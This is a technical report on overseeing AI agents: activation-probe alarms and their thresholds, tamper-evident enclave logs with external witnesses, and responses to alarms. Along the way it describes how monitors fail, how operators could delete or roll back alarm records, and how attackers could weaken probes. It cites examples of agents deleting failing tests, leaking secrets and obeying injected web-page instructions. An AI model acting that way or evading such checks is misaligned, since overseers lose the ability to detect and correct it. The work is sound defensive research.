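| **New topics and tasks,** none of them in the training data | AUROC within 0.05 of the original result on each | AUROC below 0.70 on any topic or task the package claims to cover |
| **New styles,** at least four of them absent from training | AUROC within 0.05 of the original result on each | AUROC below 0.70 on any style |
| **Ignored instructions,** where the model was told to lie but told the truth | The probe scores real lies higher, with an AUROC of at least 0.70 | The probe can't separate the two, so it may detect only the instruction |
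| **Honest and deceptive settings,** scored separately | AUROC of at least 0.70 in both | AUROC below 0.5 in either, which suggests a reversed probe |
| **Uninstructed deception,** in a blind test with models prepared by another team | The probe flags every deceptive model and clears every honest one, including those with odd habits | The probe misses a deceptive model or flags an honest one |
| **Updated model,** with the old probe and threshold | False alarm rate between half and double its old value, AUROC down by less than 0.05, and detection down by less than 10 percentage points in every category | Any one of these limits exceeded, in which case approval lapses until a repaired package passes the whole list |
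| **Pressure to look clean,** with models that an independent team prepares and keeps confidential | Detection down by less than 10 percentage points | Detection no higher than the false alarm rate, in which case a low score can't count as evidence of honesty |

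## Setting the threshold at which an alarm is raised

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm at the threshold its operator chooses. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless tasks score 0, the other five score 2, and every harmful task scores 1. A harmful task outscores a harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. If the operator can accept false alarms on 5% of harmless tasks, a threshold of 0.5 catches every harmful task. If the operator can accept them on only 1%, the threshold has to be at least 2, and the probe misses every harmful task.

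Real detectors with a high AUROC can still miss most jailbreaks when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals, including a linear probe, on twelve families of jailbreaks. On Llama 2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for one of these families. It caught 11% of those jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average on any of the four models, although the average AUROC was as high as 0.96.

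### Four attempts to turn a score into an alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out the evidence needed to justify using a probe's score as an alarm. The weakest claim is that the activations contain some information about the behaviour, which a good AUROC on new data can support. A stronger claim is that the activations improve on a capable monitor that reads the text available at the same moment. The strongest claim, that the alarm policy works, requires a threshold fixed in advance on separate data, a false alarm rate that stays within its limit on new data, and enough harmful test cases to measure detection. Gao also required at least 80% detection at both the 5% and 10% false alarm settings, but this requirement was the paper's own choice, not an accepted standard.

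Gao tested monitors in four settings. The table gives results for the version that combines activations with text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms, detection | 10% setting: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
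| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.871 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

No setting produced a valid alarm policy. The first two monitors clearly beat a text-only monitor at the 5% setting but missed the 80% target. Gao had also seen earlier results from both benchmarks, so they were weaker tests than the other two, which Gao planned before collecting any test data.

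In the AgentDojo test, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm for a case if any safe attempt at it triggered the monitor. One version of the monitor, which averages the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao's main version, which reads only the last token, caught two.

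At the 10% setting, the main version's false alarm rate was 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with activations and text. If the test cases had come from the same population as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been less than 0.2%.

This was a small test, with one model, one layer, one type of attack and 38 unsafe cases rather than the 40 Gao had required in advance. It shows that an AUROC above 0.9 is poor evidence that an activation alarm will work, though it doesn't rule out that such alarms can.

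A probe with a higher AUROC can still detect less at a given false alarm rate. In the refusal setting, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where detection fell from 72% to 57%. An approver should therefore compare probes at the false alarm rate the operator will use.

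### What counts as one false alarm

An agent's task may give the monitor dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If each chance has a false alarm rate of p, the chance of no alarm is 1 − p each time. Over n independent chances it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each check has a 5% probability of raising an alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in a task is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, with ten checks and 64% with twenty. But checks within a task are rarely independent. With ten checks, the rate per task could range from 5%, if the alarms always occurred together, to 50%, if no two ever occurred in the same task. The rate per task therefore has to be measured on whole tasks.

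*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, October 2026) measured the difference in agents that other agents try to recruit. One agent held a secret, such as a software deployment key, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent, acting as a colleague, pressed it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes refused throughout and sometimes gave in. Each time the first agent called its model for a reply or a tool command, a linear probe read the activations and predicted whether the call would leak the secret.

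Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls raised an alarm in runs where nobody asked for the secret. On new runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret. It flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent never gave in. These are good results if each alarm only sends one call for review.

False alarms do much more harm if they stop the agent. The median run in which the agent refused had 23 calls, so if each call had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 69% of these runs would have had at least one. Alarms tended to cluster in the same runs, so stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted 59% of the runs in which it refused.

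With a stricter threshold, the probe raised an alarm on only 2 of the 51 refusing runs, but it caught only 10 of the 38 leaking runs, down from 33. Raghav chose this threshold using the test runs to illustrate the trade-off, so one chosen in advance might do worse. When Raghav set a threshold using the probe's training runs, the probe raised an alarm on 29% of refusing runs instead of the intended 5%, probably because a probe gives unusually low scores to harmless examples it was trained on.

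The false alarm rate also depends on what agents are allowed to do. In further runs, the operator permitted the agent to share the secret. When the agent had just read the secret, at least 97% of disclosures exceeded the alarm threshold, whether they were permitted or forbidden. A test with few permitted disclosures would therefore underestimate the false alarms in a workplace where agents often share information legitimately.

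### How many harmless tasks the approver needs

An approver can't establish a low false alarm rate from a handful of harmless tasks. Suppose it scores m independent harmless tasks and uses the highest score as the threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and let s be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below s, which means that all m tasks scored below s. Each task has a 1 − α chance of doing so, so the chance that they all do is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the approver needs

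m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Highest acceptable false alarm rate per task | Harmless tasks needed | False alarms per million harmless tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

Gao couldn't set a threshold for the web-browsing agent because the calibration data (the harmless cases set aside for choosing the threshold) covered only 23 independent task templates, too few even for the 10% setting. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao rightly did not report this as a false alarm rate of zero.

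These numbers are minimums, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect anything. Using the highest harmless score usually sets a very strict threshold. With more tasks, the approver can use a lower score and still have 95% confidence. With 100 harmless cases in AgentDojo, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% setting and the fifth-highest for the 10% setting.

The tasks must also be independent, so a thousand calls from ten tasks count as only ten samples. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a related guarantee about the average risk of whole agent runs. It holds even when the steps within a run depend on one another, as they usually do, as long as future runs are statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold.

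### Harmless tasks from the wrong source

That condition is hard to meet, because test data rarely match what users and agents do. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The 200 prompts were well above the 59 that the formula requires for a 5% threshold, so the problem was the source of the prompts, not their number.

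Using real users' prompts to set the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% or below, but the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from about 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Much of the detection under the original threshold had depended on far more false alarms than Tehabsim and colleagues had intended to allow.

The false-alarm rate can also be much higher for one group of users than the average. At the 5% setting in AgentDojo, Gao's text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving Slack, a workplace chat service. An approver could set a separate limit for each kind of work, but would then need enough harmless tasks of each kind. A 1% limit for each of ten kinds of work would require 2,990 tasks instead of 299.

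### When almost every task is harmless

Even a correctly set threshold produces mostly false alarms if harmful tasks are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and defect in ten of them. The probe detects 70% of defections and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless tasks. Each day it raises seven correct alarms and

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

false ones. Only about one alarm in 144 is real. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, the day's 1,007 alarms take about 250 hours, or the full working day of more than 30 people.

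*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond to later ones. It also notes that designers often worsen this problem because, to avoid missing unsafe behaviour, they choose thresholds that trigger alarms easily.

Figures from OpenAI suggest that serious alarms can be rare. According to SecurityBrief, the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from tests by OpenAI staff, and none triggered the highest-level alert. The monitor wasn't an activation probe, and nobody knows how much misbehaviour it missed. But a probe with a 0.1% false alarm rate per run would have raised at least 10,000 false alarms on the same runs.

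For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about seven in a million. Certifying that rate would take about 428,000 harmless tasks. The company has enough traffic, but nobody could carefully check that many tasks. If the approver used them unchecked, about four of the 428,000 would be defections. Because the threshold would be the highest score in the sample, a single high-scoring defection could raise it enough that similar defections would not raise an alarm.

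A second check on each alarm is therefore a more realistic way to reduce the number of alarms than an extremely strict threshold. This check should have information that the probe lacks. When Raghav required the probe and a text monitor that read the same input to agree, the best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaking runs. The probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on interrupted runs.

### Whether activations can improve on the text

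An approver should also ask whether a text monitor would do as well as the probe at the same false alarm rate, since a text monitor wouldn't need access to the model's activations. Gao argues that, in principle, a perfect reader of the text would do at least as well as a probe.

Let O be everything the monitored model has read so far. The model's weights are fixed, so its activations A are a function of that text, A = f(O). A probe applies some rule h to the activations, and h(A) is the same as h(f(O)), which is a rule applied to the text. In the notation of information theory,

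I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where Y is the behaviour the monitor tries to predict. Once someone knows O, learning A gives them no further information about Y.

Real monitors can still benefit from activations because their data and computing power are limited. The monitored model has already turned the text into a form that a linear probe can use, while a small text classifier would have to learn to do this from a few thousand labelled examples. A text monitor may also lack part of O, such as a hidden system prompt, in which case a fuller transcript might help as much as activations would.

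Gao's results fit this explanation. At the 5% setting, adding activations raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but did not improve it in AgentDojo. The gain was largest for high-stakes requests, where the text monitor was the simplest and used only words and phrases. For refusals and AgentDojo, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

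Raghav's comparison suggests that training on the task matters more than access to activations. On the Qwen3-32B test runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. A simple classifier that counts words reached 0.96 after training on the same labelled calls, while a commercial text monitor that hadn't been trained on the task reached 0.75.

Gao found that extracting activations added no measurable delay for a single request and less than 0.1% for a batch of eight. However, a word-counting classifier also needs little computing power, and it avoids the difficult job of proving where the activations came from. An approver should therefore test a trained text classifier against every proposed probe, and prefer the probe only if it detects more at the chosen false alarm rate. The secrets in Raghav's scenarios were fixed strings, and the scenarios were built from one template, so the probe may have a larger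 advantage when agents reword or encode what they leak.

### A threshold that is hard to change

Staff can't raise the threshold of a probe in an enclave until the approver signs a new detector package, whereas on an ordinary server they could raise it within minutes. If a threshold meant to produce 0.1% false alarms produces 1%, the company with a million daily tasks will receive 10,000 false alarms a day until the approver responds. Before settling on a threshold, the approver should run the probe on live work for a few weeks and count its alarms without acting on them.

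Shire and Kim found that model updates can also make a well-chosen threshold unsuitable. Their repair recalculates the threshold on stored harmless prompts. The approver could sign this procedure instead of a fixed number, so that the new threshold doesn't have to wait for approval after every update. The signed package would contain the prompts and the intended false alarm rate, and the enclave would calculate the threshold.

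The stored prompts would then need as much protection as the probe's weights. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, tampering with 1% of the stored prompts left the probe catching less than 2% of harmful prompts. Including a hash of the stored prompts in the detector package would expose later tampering, but the approver would still have to check the original set.

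The enclave could also test automatically whether an old threshold still works after an update. Shire and Kim's method uses the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores before and after the update. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, about 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. If an update raises the average by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above it, and about 9% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold. This check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of them. Shire and Kim's check also correctly cleared 90% of the remaining cases.

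Neither check is enough if the operator wants the probe to fail. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the update targeted three categories of harm. For one category, three of the attacker's five attempts reduced detection without triggering either check. Shire and Kim caught all three of these attempts by measuring detection on labelled harmful prompts that the attacker didn't have, but they designed this test after seeing the attack's results. An AI company normally produces its own model updates, so the approver should keep such prompts secret and run this test itself.

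Frequent updates also weaken the statistical guarantee. Each new threshold certified at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of allowing too many false alarms. Over 20 independent updates, the chance that at least one threshold fails could reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the approver could allow a 0.25% risk for each update. For a 1% false alarm rate, that raises the number of harmless tasks needed for each update from 299 to 597.

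The approver could also put two thresholds in the package, a low one that sends a single call for review and a high one that interrupts the agent. Raghav recommends this, with the high threshold set on whole runs that the probe wasn't trained on. The enclave signs the score along with the decision, so an auditor can later calculate, without rerunning the model, how many alarms other thresholds would have raised.

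## Recording alarms so that they cannot be deleted or withheld

An enclave can sign an alarm, but the operator still controls the machine's power, its network connection and the disks where the enclave stores its records. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can pause an enclave for any length of time, crash it, and give it old data when it restarts. Encryption doesn't reveal that the data is old, because it is genuine data that the enclave encrypted earlier.

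A good log ensures that someone outside the company notices within a limited time if the operator does any of these things, but no log can stop the operator from doing them.

### From a chain of records to a tree

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. If someone deletes or edits record 3, record 4 still contains the hash of the original, which no longer matches any record in the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

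Checking an old record in a chain is slow because the checker has to work through all the later ones. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events took 3 KB of data with the tree, whereas a chain might need 800 MB.

Their design is a kind of Merkle tree. The enclave hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity:

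record's hash = Hash(0x00 ‖ record)

pair's hash = Hash(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The symbol ‖ means the values are joined. The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

Suppose the log has eight records and an auditor wants proof that it includes record 4. The operator supplies the record and three hashes: one for record 3, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 4 and combines the result with record 3's hash to get the hash of 3–4. The auditor then combines that with the hash of 1–2 to get the hash of 1–4, and combines this with the hash of 5–8 to get the root. If this root matches the one the enclave signed, record 4 is in the log.

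Each extra hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover, so 20 hashes cover 2^20 = 1,048,576 records. A hash is usually 32 bytes long, so the proof for a log of about a million records takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

The company with a million daily tasks would produce such a log in about a day. After nearly three years the log would have a billion records, and a proof would take 30 hashes.

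A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. If the auditor knows the root for the first four records, the operator supplies the hash of the group of records 5–8. The auditor combines the two and checks that the result is the new root. For a million records, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Keeping such a log takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which would be about 150 million a day.

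### Witnesses outside the company

After each batch of records, the enclave signs a tree head, which contains the root, the number of records and the time. If only the operator keeps the tree heads, nobody else can tell whether the log has changed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that when a company runs its own audit log, outsiders still have to trust the company, even if the log can show signs of tampering.

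The enclave should send each tree head to several independent witnesses, such as a regulator, an auditor and a university. Each witness keeps the latest head and accepts a new one only with proof that the log still contains every earlier entry unchanged.

The operator might show different logs to different witnesses, for example by copying the enclave's stored state to a second machine and running both. The regulator would see one log, while the other recorded the agents that set off alarms. Each log would pass every test when checked alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and leave the method for comparing logs to other work. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots prove that the log has split, but someone has to see both.

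One solution is to accept a head only if three of four witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three have at least two witnesses in common, so the operator would have to corrupt two witnesses to get conflicting heads accepted. The system also keeps working if one witness is offline.

*Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for AI agents' actions, cites earlier work that would reduce the number of witnesses needed. In that work, each machine keeps its history in a small trusted memory where entries can be added but never changed, so the machine can't sign two versions of it. Two signatures out of three would then be enough.

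*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* publishes hashes on a blockchain instead and keeps sensitive content off it. The hashes can show that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. The paper notes that time-stamping services and transparency logs may offer similar protection without a blockchain, under different trust assumptions.

### A counter that can't run backwards

Witnesses can detect that a record was deleted only if they have received a head that covers it. Suppose an alarm is recorded after one head is sent, and before the next is sent the operator crashes the enclave and restores its disk to the state before the alarm. The enclave would continue from the older state, and its next head would be consistent with every head the witnesses had received.

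A monotonic counter, which can only go up, lets the enclave detect outdated saved state. Burke and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the enclave increases the counter each time it saves its state, hashes the state together with the new value, and signs the result. When it restarts, it compares the saved value with the counter. If the saved value is 500 and the counter is at 501, the disk contains old data.

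Early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves had trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV, which protect whole virtual machines, don't, so operators have to add a separate security chip or use a counter service. Hardware counters can also be slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured 13 increases a second on Intel's platform. An operator with ten million requests a day would produce about 116 records a second, so each increase would have to cover at least nine records. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in common security chips also wear out fairly quickly.

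A counter service that keeps the value in the memory of several machines is faster than a hardware counter, though *Trust Management as a Service* describes it as less robust. When an AI company owns its data centre, a service run by the witnesses is probably still the better choice, because the company has physical access to any chip on its servers.

Counters can also make an accident look like an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that if a server crashes after the counter increases but before the new state is saved, the enclave can't distinguish the crash from an attack. Moving an enclave to another server causes a similar problem unless the counter's value moves too. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a way to transfer the value.

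Operators sometimes have a good reason to return to an earlier version, for example when an update breaks the service. Burke and colleagues built REBOUND, which permits authorised rollbacks and records who requested each one and why. In tests on software releases, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to complex ones. A monitor could use the same approach to restore an earlier detector package without rolling back the alarm log.

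### Logging before the answer leaves

The operator could also crash the enclave after the probe raises an alarm but before the enclave saves it. The counter wouldn't have changed, so it wouldn't show that an alarm was lost. To prevent this, the enclave can hold back the model's answer or command until the record is saved in the log, so that an operator that destroys the alarm also loses the output.

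*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that logs disclosures of user data rather than alarms. It runs an AI agent in one enclave and a log in another. Before the agent sends a user's data to an outside service, it records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and waits for the log to confirm. On a benchmark in which agents frequently call outside services, this slowed tasks by 0.44%. CORDE ran on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, so the same servers could run a probe.

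CORDE also makes it hard for the operator to write to one log and show users another. The log's enclave creates its own signing key, whose public half identifies the log. Users check that the agent's enclave reports the same key before they send it anything. A monitor should include this key in its attestation so that a regulator knows which log to read.

CORDE relies on trusted hardware to protect its log from tampering, so it doesn't need outside witnesses. This is convenient, but an operator with a stolen attestation key could imitate both enclaves. It seems wise for a company that owns its servers to use outside witnesses as well.

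### Heartbeats

The enclave should send a signed tree head, or heartbeat, on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing message is noticeable. Similarly, each Certificate Transparency log has a maximum delay for adding new entries, and if it receives none in that period, it must sign the same root again with a new timestamp.

For a monitor, each witness could send the enclave a new nonce every minute, and the enclave would include it in a signed heartbeat, so that the operator can't replay an old one. Each heartbeat would also give the total number of records, so witnesses would notice at the next heartbeat if the operator blocked only the alarms. A witness that has received 1,000,000 records and sees a total of 1,000,001 can ask for the missing one.

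The interval limits how long an alarm can stay hidden. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can escape inspection for up to twice the maximum delay, because the log may take the full delay to add it and then show readers a head that is equally old. If the delay and the head's age were each limited to one minute, an alarm could stay hidden for two minutes. The nonce and a short deadline for replies would remove most of the second minute.

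An enclave could sign a final head before each shutdown for planned maintenance, and the witnesses would treat any other silence as unexplained. Similarly, when a certificate log closes, its operator publishes a final head, after which nobody can add entries unnoticed.

### A deletion, a rollback and a network cut

Suppose the enclave sends a heartbeat every minute, the witnesses report a problem after three missed heartbeats, and an auditor downloads all the records at midnight.

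At 9:00, the probe flags an agent that deleted a failing test instead of repairing the code, and the enclave logs the alarm as record 700,000. At 10:00, an administrator deletes the record from the disk. The heartbeats continue normally, because the enclave needs only a few hashes from the old tree to add new records. The auditor discovers the deletion at midnight, 14 hours later, because the root computed from the remaining records doesn't match the witnesses' copy.

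The auditor has to download the full records, not just their hashes, because the administrator might have deleted a record but kept its hash. If each record takes about 500 bytes, a million take 500 MB. Checking a random sample would take less data but would probably miss a single deletion. The check also can't restore a deleted record. Since the records are small, the enclave should send copies to the witnesses, which would make deleting the operator's copy pointless.

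**Rollback.** Suppose the counter is at 500 at 12:00. At 12:00:30, the probe raises an alarm. The enclave logs it, increases the counter to 501 and releases the agent's command. Ten seconds later, the operator cuts the power and restores the disk to its 12:00 state. When the enclave restarts, it halts because the value saved on the disk is 500 and the counter is at 501. The witnesses do not receive the heartbeats due at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03, so they detect a problem 2 minutes and 20 seconds after the power cut. The counter shows that records are missing but not what they contained, which is another reason to send each record to the witnesses immediately.

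The operator could start a new enclave with an empty log, but the new enclave would have a different signing key, and the witnesses would see that the old log had stopped without a final head.

**Network cut.** At 14:00:10, the enclave loses its connection to the witnesses. Three heartbeats fail to arrive, and the witnesses report the silence at 14:03, 2 minutes 50 seconds after the cut. If the connection returns, the enclave sends the missing records and proof that the log has only grown, so any alarm from the gap arrives late but intact. If it never returns, the witnesses know only when the silence began, and the parties have to do whatever they agreed in advance.

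### What to put in each record

Each log entry needs the fields of the attested record, along with a sequence number, a timestamp and the previous entry's hash. The enclave should log every request, whether or not it raises an alarm. The total number of entries then helps an auditor estimate coverage, and the operator can't tell from the traffic which encrypted entries are alarms.

Burke and colleagues point out that many auditing rules are based on the principle that an audit can't rely on evidence supplied by the party under audit. A separate program in the enclave should therefore write the log, and the agent should be unable to add or change entries.

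*AI Identity* (2026) found that no standard for agents' audit logs was in wide use. *NovaFabric* signs a complete record of each agent session, adds a trusted timestamp and keeps a separate tree for each customer. Separate trees would let customers check their own records without learning how much work the operator does for others.

Recording scores and hashes instead of text protects users' conversations and companies' code, though not perfectly. If a request is short or predictable, someone could guess it, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. The enclave can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing and giving that value only to the customer. Even without any text, a public list of alarms might reveal which customer was under suspicion. Laurie and colleagues warn of a similar problem with certificate logs, which can expose website names that outsiders would otherwise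 struggle to find.

Different readers should therefore see different parts of the log:

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Public | Tree heads and the total number of records |
| Customer | Records of its own requests, with the score encrypted so that a malicious customer can't use it to improve an attack |
| Witnesses and auditor | All records, including scores and alarms, but no text |
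| Investigator | The text behind a particular alarm, after approval |

### Sealed text and the conditions for opening it

An investigator can't tell from a probe score of 0.6 whether an agent sabotaged a program or wrote a story about sabotage, so the enclave has to keep the text of each conversation. It can encrypt the text, store the encrypted file on the operator's disks and put the file's hash in the log. A request of 2,000 tokens takes up about 8 KB, so a million such requests a day would take up about 8 GB a day.

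In ordinary sealed storage, only an approved enclave can decrypt the file. This protects users, but it also lets the operator block access by switching off the enclave or destroying the file. The enclave should therefore also send an encrypted copy of each alarm to a witness. A thousand alarms a day would add only about 8 MB, or more if agents read long files. The decryption key for these copies could be split between the regulator, an independent auditor and the company. Any two of them could then open the copies, but the company could not open them alone or stop the other two from doing so.

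People often don't need to read the saved conversations themselves. CORDE has an investigation agent that examines them inside the enclave and releases only a report. In one demonstration, a user told an AI agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The user found the disclosure in the log. The investigation agent then identified the web page as the cause, and its report left out the secret. A regulator could use a similar agent to check whether an alarm involved real sabotage.

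Such answers can still leak information. Duddu and He's system answers questions about private documents inside an enclave. They found that isolation alone didn't prevent leaks, because the model could repeat sensitive details in its answers. They trained the model not to quote such details and added a filter that rewrites answers that reveal too much. An investigation agent can also make mistakes, or be misled by the same malicious text as the first agent, so a person would still need to read the original in serious cases.

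A workable rule might allow decryption only for a numbered alarm that a second check has confirmed, with a written reason and the agreement of two key holders. The key holders would send their shares to an enclave at the auditor's site, which would log the request before decrypting anything. CORDE likewise logs each of its reports before releasing it, so the user can see exactly what the provider learned. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid misconduct that users could discover, which works only if users check the log. For a company's internal agents, the regulator would have to check it instead.

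The company shouldn't keep harmless conversations forever. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for checking which model a provider used, lets the provider delete its audit data after a set period if the user hasn't asked for a check. The operator of a monitor could delete text in the same way, as long as it could prove that it hadn't also deleted the text behind an alarm. Crosby and Wallach's tree allows this proof because each hash can include a summary of the records below it, such as the number of alarms and the latest deletion date. If a branch has no alarms and its latest deletion date has passed, the operator can delete the contents, keep the hash and prove that it followed the rule.

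## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it in time. Suppose the probe flags a coding agent that is about to delete the failing test it was supposed to repair. The system could record the score and let the deletion go ahead, or it could shut down the server and interrupt everyone else using it. Responses milder than a shutdown affect only one action or one agent. A short delay may be justified even if the probe is too inaccurate to justify a shutdown.

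### Six responses

| Response | Delay before it takes effect | Cost of a false alarm | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | None, but it prevents nothing | One log entry | Nobody needs to |
| Send for review | Minutes to hours, while the agent keeps working | About 15 minutes of a reviewer's time | The reviewer |
| Hold the pending action | None, if the probe scores the action before it runs | About half a second for an automated check, or 15 minutes or more for a person | The automated check or the reviewer |
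| Restrict tools | The agent's next call | The task may fail or stay unfinished | Staff whose accounts the agent can't reach |
| Slow the hardware | Well under a millisecond after the signal arrives, in simulation | Slower work for everyone sharing the chip | Whoever controls the trigger |
| Stop the hardware | About a microsecond for a triggered switch, or days for an expiring licence | Lost work for everyone on the machine | The holders of the switch's keys |

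The half-second is roughly what a Llama Guard check took in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment.

An operator can also end a run without wasting all its work. *Learn then Bet* (2026) suggests returning the best result so far or passing the remaining work to a cheaper model. The paper gives statistical guarantees on how often a rule wrongly interrupts an agent, but they don't cover whether either response helps.

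Reversing a response is easier if someone has prepared for it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, requires a script for undoing each action and tests the action on a simulated copy of the network first. A monitor could similarly save an agent's files and permissions before restricting its tools.

Some responses to an alarm also continue until a person ends them. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), an alarm can send every later prompt in a stream to stricter review, even after the monitor has discarded the evidence that triggered the alarm. The policy should name who can end such a response.

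### How quickly the response has to come

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how soon monitors detect that a coding agent has started doing something harmful. They used language models to generate runs based on 127 incident patterns, such as stealing data or destroying a database, and marked the step where each harmful run departed from its task. They counted an alarm as timely if it came at that step or within the next three. Earlier alarms didn't count, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet.

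| | 847 text-matching rules | GPT-4.1-mini reading each step |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Share of those flagged in time | 23% | 89% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |

An alarm at a random step would have been timely 24% of the time, so the rules did no better than chance. Despite their high detection rate, they raised the alarm five steps too early on average, in response to harmless code.

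These figures come from only 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4% of harmless runs, and only 59% of its detections were timely. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the harmless examples. They didn't test any activation probes.

Three steps may not give people long to react. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, three steps last 30 seconds, and the agent would take 90 steps during a 15-minute review. The review would come too late unless the system held the agent's actions in the meantime.

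A probe may give even less warning. On the runs Raghav used for development, the probe for Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.96 for identifying the call that was about to leak a secret. One call earlier, the AUROC was only 0.75. For predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret, it was 0.53, close to guessing. A person probably couldn't act on a warning this late, though an automatic hold could.

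The hold also has to cover everything the agent sends. In 44% of the Qwen3-32B leaks that Raghav reports, the secret appeared in the agent's ordinary reply, so a system that held only tool commands would have let those secrets through.

### When acting on an alarm does more harm than good

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied language-model critics that try to correct an agent partway through its task. Their interventions made agents that usually succeeded do worse, in some cases far worse, and improved agents that usually failed by only about one to three percentage points. Holding an action probably disrupts an agent less, because it doesn't tell the agent to change course.

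Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out when stopping a robot is worth the cost of false alarms. Let p be the share of runs that would fail and d the share of those failures that the monitor catches. Let S be the average saving from stopping a failure early, and C the cost of stopping a good run. In simplified form, stopping pays only if the false alarm rate is below

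f* = p/(1 − p) × dS/C.

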